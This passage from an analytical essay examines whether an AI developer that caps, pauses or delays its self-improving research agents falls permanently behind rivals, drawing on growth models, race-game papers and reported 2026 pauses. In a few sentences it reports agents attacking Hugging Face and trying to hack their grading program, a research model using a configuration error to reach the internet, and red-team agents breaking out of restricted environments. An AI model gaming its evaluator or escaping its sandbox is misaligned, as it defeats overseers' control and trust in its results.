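- Capped developer, E = 0.4: A = (1 + 0.66t)^(5/3)
- Rival, E = 0.8: A = (1 + 0.22t)^5
- Rival with stronger feedback, E = 1.1: A = 1/(1 − 0.11t)^10

| Time since the cap | Capped developer's A | Rival's A at E = 0.8 | Ratio | Rival's A at E = 1.1 | Ratio |
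|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 4.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 4 years | 8.6 | 23 | 2.7 | 330 | 38 |

At E = 0.8, neither developer's progress accelerates, but the capped developer still falls behind. By the fourth year, the rival's growth rate has fallen to 0.59 a year and the capped developer's to 0.30. The capped developer reaches its rival's two-year level one year after the rival did, and its four-year level four and a half years after. It would lose ground much faster in an explosion.

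Step 5 can therefore be right about a capped developer even if premise 2 is wrong. If both developers kept improving their agents at E = 0.8, a head start would shrink as a ratio. The gap in the table opens because one developer has given up a feedback loop that the other still has.

The result changes somewhat if staff and chips grow steadily instead of staying fixed. With P below 1, feedback makes the rival grow 1/(1−P) times as fast as it would from those inputs alone. The capped developer gets no such boost, so its growth rate is lower than the rival's by P times the rival's rate. If the rival grows at 1.1 a year and P is 0.2, the calibration's cautious figure, the difference is 0.22 a year. Without copying, the capped developer would then fall three months further behind every year.

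Copying can stop the gap from growing. In the equation for the gap, a shortfall of 0.22 is the leader's fixed advantage. If being ahead does not itself widen the lead (λ = 0), the gap settles at 0.22/δ, where δ is the rate at which copying closes it. If copying alone would halve the gap in six months, δ is 1.39 a year and the gap settles at 0.16, a capability ratio of 1.17. At growth of 1.1 a year, the capped developer is then about 1.7 months behind. If halving the gap takes two years, δ is 0.35, the ratio settles at 1.9, and the developer is about seven months behind.

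The rival's growth rate cancels out of this calculation, and the lag in months is P times the halving time, divided by 0.69. Stronger feedback therefore makes the cap more expensive:

| P | Shortfall a year | Lag if copying halves a gap in 6 months | Lag if it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.7 months | 7 months |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 3.5 months | 14 months |
| 0.56 | 0.62 | 4.8 months | 19 months |

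Gan's main scenario assumes, rather than measures, a copying rate that halves a gap in about six months. A leader that kept its methods and agents private could make copying much slower. If λ rose to match δ, or if P reached 1, the lag would have no limit.

The developer can also recover part of the lost loop without raising the cap. As methods improve, the same agents become cheaper to run, so the developer can run more of them. This helps only until the agents have found most of the improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model.

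A developer that settles for good-enough research agents may lose more ground in research than in sales. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better training methods, from the broad capabilities that make AI useful across the economy. A rival's agents could become much better at the narrow work while the products it sells improved more slowly.

### Agents that stop at a target

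A limit on goals doesn't have to slow research in this way. Suppose a developer tells its agents to cut the cost of a training run by a tenth and then stop. When they succeed, it asks them to cut the new cost by a tenth. Between ten and eleven such cuts triple efficiency, so one every five weeks would sustain growth of 1.1 a year. The developer can keep setting these tasks indefinitely and can use more capable agents for each new one.

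The developer loses progress when its agents stop. If people took a week to choose each new target while the agents sat idle, the cycle would last six weeks instead of five, and progress would be a sixth slower. An agent might also stop at a change that saves 10 percent when the next idea would have saved 30. The developer would need more than three further rounds of 10 percent to match that. It could reduce both losses by choosing targets in advance or asking for larger savings.

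In return, the developer's agents are under less pressure to go further than it wants. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that they also tried to hack the program grading them. An agent that can stop at a set score has no reason to cheat its way to a higher one. It may still cheat to reach the set score, so a bounded goal is only a partial safeguard. But a developer can have this safeguard without capping its own progress, and step 5 does not apply to such a developer.

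### Pauses and waiting periods

If a developer stops for three months and then resumes with the same staff and chips, it reaches every later level three months later than it otherwise would, whatever the value of E. It is "permanently behind" only in the sense that nothing in the equation makes up the lost time. Copying or a growing supply of chips can make up that time.

A real pause can also set a developer back by less time than the pause lasts, because companies rarely stop everything. The delay can be longer than the pause if staff or customers leave. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, which gives some idea of how much time a developer might lose.

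The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before the model's limited release. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

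During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. So part of the pause went to security work that OpenAI needed to do anyway.

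NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. The two pauses lasted about 26 days in total. Even if all progress stopped during that time, the loss would be about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The uncertainty on a single model's score is several points, so public rankings could not show a loss this small.

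Anthropic chose a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security by January. He says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work, and quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial".

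At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress comes to 1.6 points. If Anthropic's models are gaining about 30 points a year internally, it comes to about 3.5. Both figures are well below the average 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models. A rival only a few weeks behind could still pass Anthropic in that time, and in December it was still too early to say whether one would.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that is closer to a good-enough standard than a pause is. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Research continues during the wait, but with older agents. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

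If P is below 1, the total delay from waiting in every generation is limited, rather than growing by the full wait each time. The older agents make research slightly slower, so the next agents arrive slightly late, which delays the ones after them by less, and so on. If outside inputs grow steadily, the delays add up to P/(1−P) times the wait. With P at 0.4, a 14-day wait eventually puts a developer about nine days behind where it would have been, and a wait of 60 to 90 days puts it 40 to 60 days behind. With P at 0.8, the delay is four times the wait. If P is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a developer that waited while its competitors didn't would keep falling further behind them.

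If all developers waited, the whole field would slow when feedback is strong. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year delay, gains could compound at no more than 0.81 a year. Another 90 days of delay would lower that limit to 0.54. The feedback would still be self-sustaining, but people would have more time between rounds to check the agents' work.

### Staying within three months of a rival

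A developer might instead define "good enough" relative to its rivals and aim to stay within three months of the leader. It loses little as long as it meets this target, because its capability grows as fast as the leader's. At a growth rate of 1.1 a year, a three-month lag means the leader is 1.3 times as capable. If everyone's growth became ten times as fast, the same lag would make the leader almost 16 times as capable. A developer that chose the target because the capability gap seemed small would have to shorten the lag as progress sped up.

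The target also restrains a developer only as much as its rival is restrained. Suppose two developers each resolve to stay within three months of the other. Both meet their target at any shared pace, including a standstill. But if one speeds up because of a lucky discovery or a new investor, the other has to follow, and neither has a reason to slow down afterwards. Small accelerations therefore accumulate, with no upper limit on the pace.

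A developer also needs to know how capable its rivals' models are, but public rankings leave out unreleased ones. It would have to guess at those, and guessing high to be safe would push it to go faster than its own target required.

### A cap that every developer adopts

Step 5 fails if every capable developer adopts the same cap, and in 2026 the two leading companies both proposed shared limits.

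In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors, together with the attack on Hugging Face, had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
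3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He thought "even an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not call for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, partly through limits on chip sales.

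In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In both cases it would halt for long only under conditions that have not yet arisen, though it accepts delays of weeks on its own.

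A few hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

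A developer could stay at the agreed perplexity and still have steadily better research agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It also wouldn't capture improvements like those in Weco's system, where the software around the model got better but the model stayed the same.

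Diario TI points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei's proposal gives more of this work to the state, with public agencies or licensed third parties testing models and able to block their training or release. Without some check of this kind, every developer has to worry that it is the only one keeping to the cap.

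Breaking the agreement also gets easier as chips accumulate. In Gan's main scenario, a two-year joint pause more than halves the time a follower would need to reach the leader's level. Those who check compliance would therefore have to detect violations faster each year.

A shared cap also erases a lead, while a shared speed limit lengthens it. If every developer has to stop at the same level, a follower six months behind catches up within six months of the leader reaching it. If every developer has to work at half its former pace, the capability ratio stays the same and the six-month lead becomes 12 months. A leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit.

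This partly supports the suspicion that met Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to have very bad results, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden newcomers far more than large, established companies. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, one of which, Accenture, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

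Pacing could serve the leader's commercial interests and still make AI development safer, so the suspicion does not settle whether it is a good idea. It is a reason to have someone other than the leader set the pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all run or chair rivals of Anthropic, and all three supported a slower pace. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought it would lock in Anthropic's lead.

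Verification is a harder problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* examines Amodei's comparison with the SALT arms control agreements. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

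### Whether competition removes companies that settle

Even without an explosion, competition might remove a developer that settles. Economists have long argued that markets remove companies that fail to maximise profit, because more profitable companies reinvest more, grow faster and eventually take over the industry.

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, applied this reasoning to companies that satisfice, meaning that they keep their way of working while they earn enough and look for a better one when they don't. Competition can then produce much the same result as if every company maximised profit, provided that a few companies (the "remnant") keep searching even when they are doing well. This condition matches the assumption in step 5 that at least one capable rival doesn't settle.

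But selection can be slow. If two companies start out the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 25 percent, the slower one still has 40 percent of their combined business after ten years and 12 percent after fifty. Winter's companies also search again when their results are poor. A developer that lost too many customers because of its standard for agents could raise the standard. It would then have to catch up, which followers in AI have so far done within months.

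*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, a 1982 book by Winter and Richard Nelson, reports simulations of whole industries. Industries with rapid technical change tended to become more concentrated in a few companies, but less so when companies focused on imitating rather than innovating. AI has both rapid change and a lot of imitation, which the simulations suggest push concentration in opposite directions, so the result again depends on how easily rivals can copy.

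Maximising profit can also endanger a company. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled an entrepreneur who raises money from investors for a risky business and decides how much of its earnings to pay out. If the entrepreneur maximises expected total dividends, counting later ones for less, the company is certain to go bankrupt eventually. Many other payout policies are profitable enough to attract investors and still give the company some chance of surviving forever.

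This happens because the maximiser pays out cash that a more cautious owner would keep. Its reserve never rises above a certain level, so a long enough run of bad luck will exhaust it. If the chance of such a run were 2 percent a year, the company would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200. If a cautious company lets its reserve keep growing, its risk of failure falls each year, and can fall fast enough that the company may never fail.

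This undermines the general claim that only maximisers survive, but it helps a capped developer less than it seems to. The company in the model fails through bad luck, whereas the danger in step 5 is losing customers to a rival that has built something better. Dutta and Radner's result is more relevant to how companies pay for the race. A developer that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to chips to stay ahead would struggle to survive a bad year, and a rival that was content to be a few months behind might outlast it.

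Their point that investors will fund companies that don't maximise also applies here. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the waiting period and explained the delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons, but investors did not obviously treat a six-week delay as a permanent loss.

### Whether belief in the argument makes it true

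Developers act on what they expect to happen, so the argument could influence the race even if it is wrong. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

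Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, both teams know this, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the rival has to lower its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it slightly less than a 30 percent chance of building a successful AI. With an enmity of 0.4, the rival values the leader's success at 0.6. The leader succeeds half the time, so staying behind is worth 0.3 to the rival and it gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, staying behind is worth nothing, so the rival overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

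The argument about research agents implies that losing is permanent for a follower. If a follower believes this, it has something like the higher enmity, and the leader has to respond even if it thinks the argument is wrong. The belief alone makes it harder for either team to be careful, even though no lead has compounded in this example.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, which could help rivals agree on a shared limit but also let them see how close the race is. Information about safety practices, which embedded evaluators could provide, is less likely to reveal this.

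A later model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives a similar result for two competing countries. According to The New Indian Express, the outcome of the race depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one of the model's four outcomes, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will keep going. As the winner's supposed advantage grows, an agreement makes sense to both sides in fewer situations. Donald Trump's response to Amodei's proposal, "whoever wins AI wins", assumes the largest possible advantage.

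How much trust an agreement needs also depends on this belief. Suppose a developer values joint restraint at 10 and racing at 6, whatever its rival does. If holding back alone would set it back only a few months, it might value that outcome at 5. Restraint is then the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to hold back too. If it believes that holding back alone means permanent defeat, worth 0, it needs to be at least 60 percent confident. An agreement with weak verification might be enough in the first case but not in the second.

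Believing the argument can also make some of its premises truer. Investors who expect the leader to become impossible to catch give it more money for chips, which strengthens the loop in premise 2. Developers who expect research agents to decide the race keep their best ones private, which slows copying and supports premise 3.

But followers who hold the same belief expect to lose everything, which gives them more reason to poach staff, pool their methods or steal the leader's models. The belief also gives governments more reason to intervene. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Chinese state media have already called Amodei's proposal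 an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Developers' beliefs can start a race and make settling look irrational to everyone in it, without making any lead permanent. They can't change how quickly research gets harder, how long a training run takes or how much an extra agent contributes when chips are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic know their own research agents better than any outsider does, and in 2026 both accepted delays of weeks while competing closely with each other. Whatever they believe about a permanent cap, they did not behave as if a short pause would make them lose the race.
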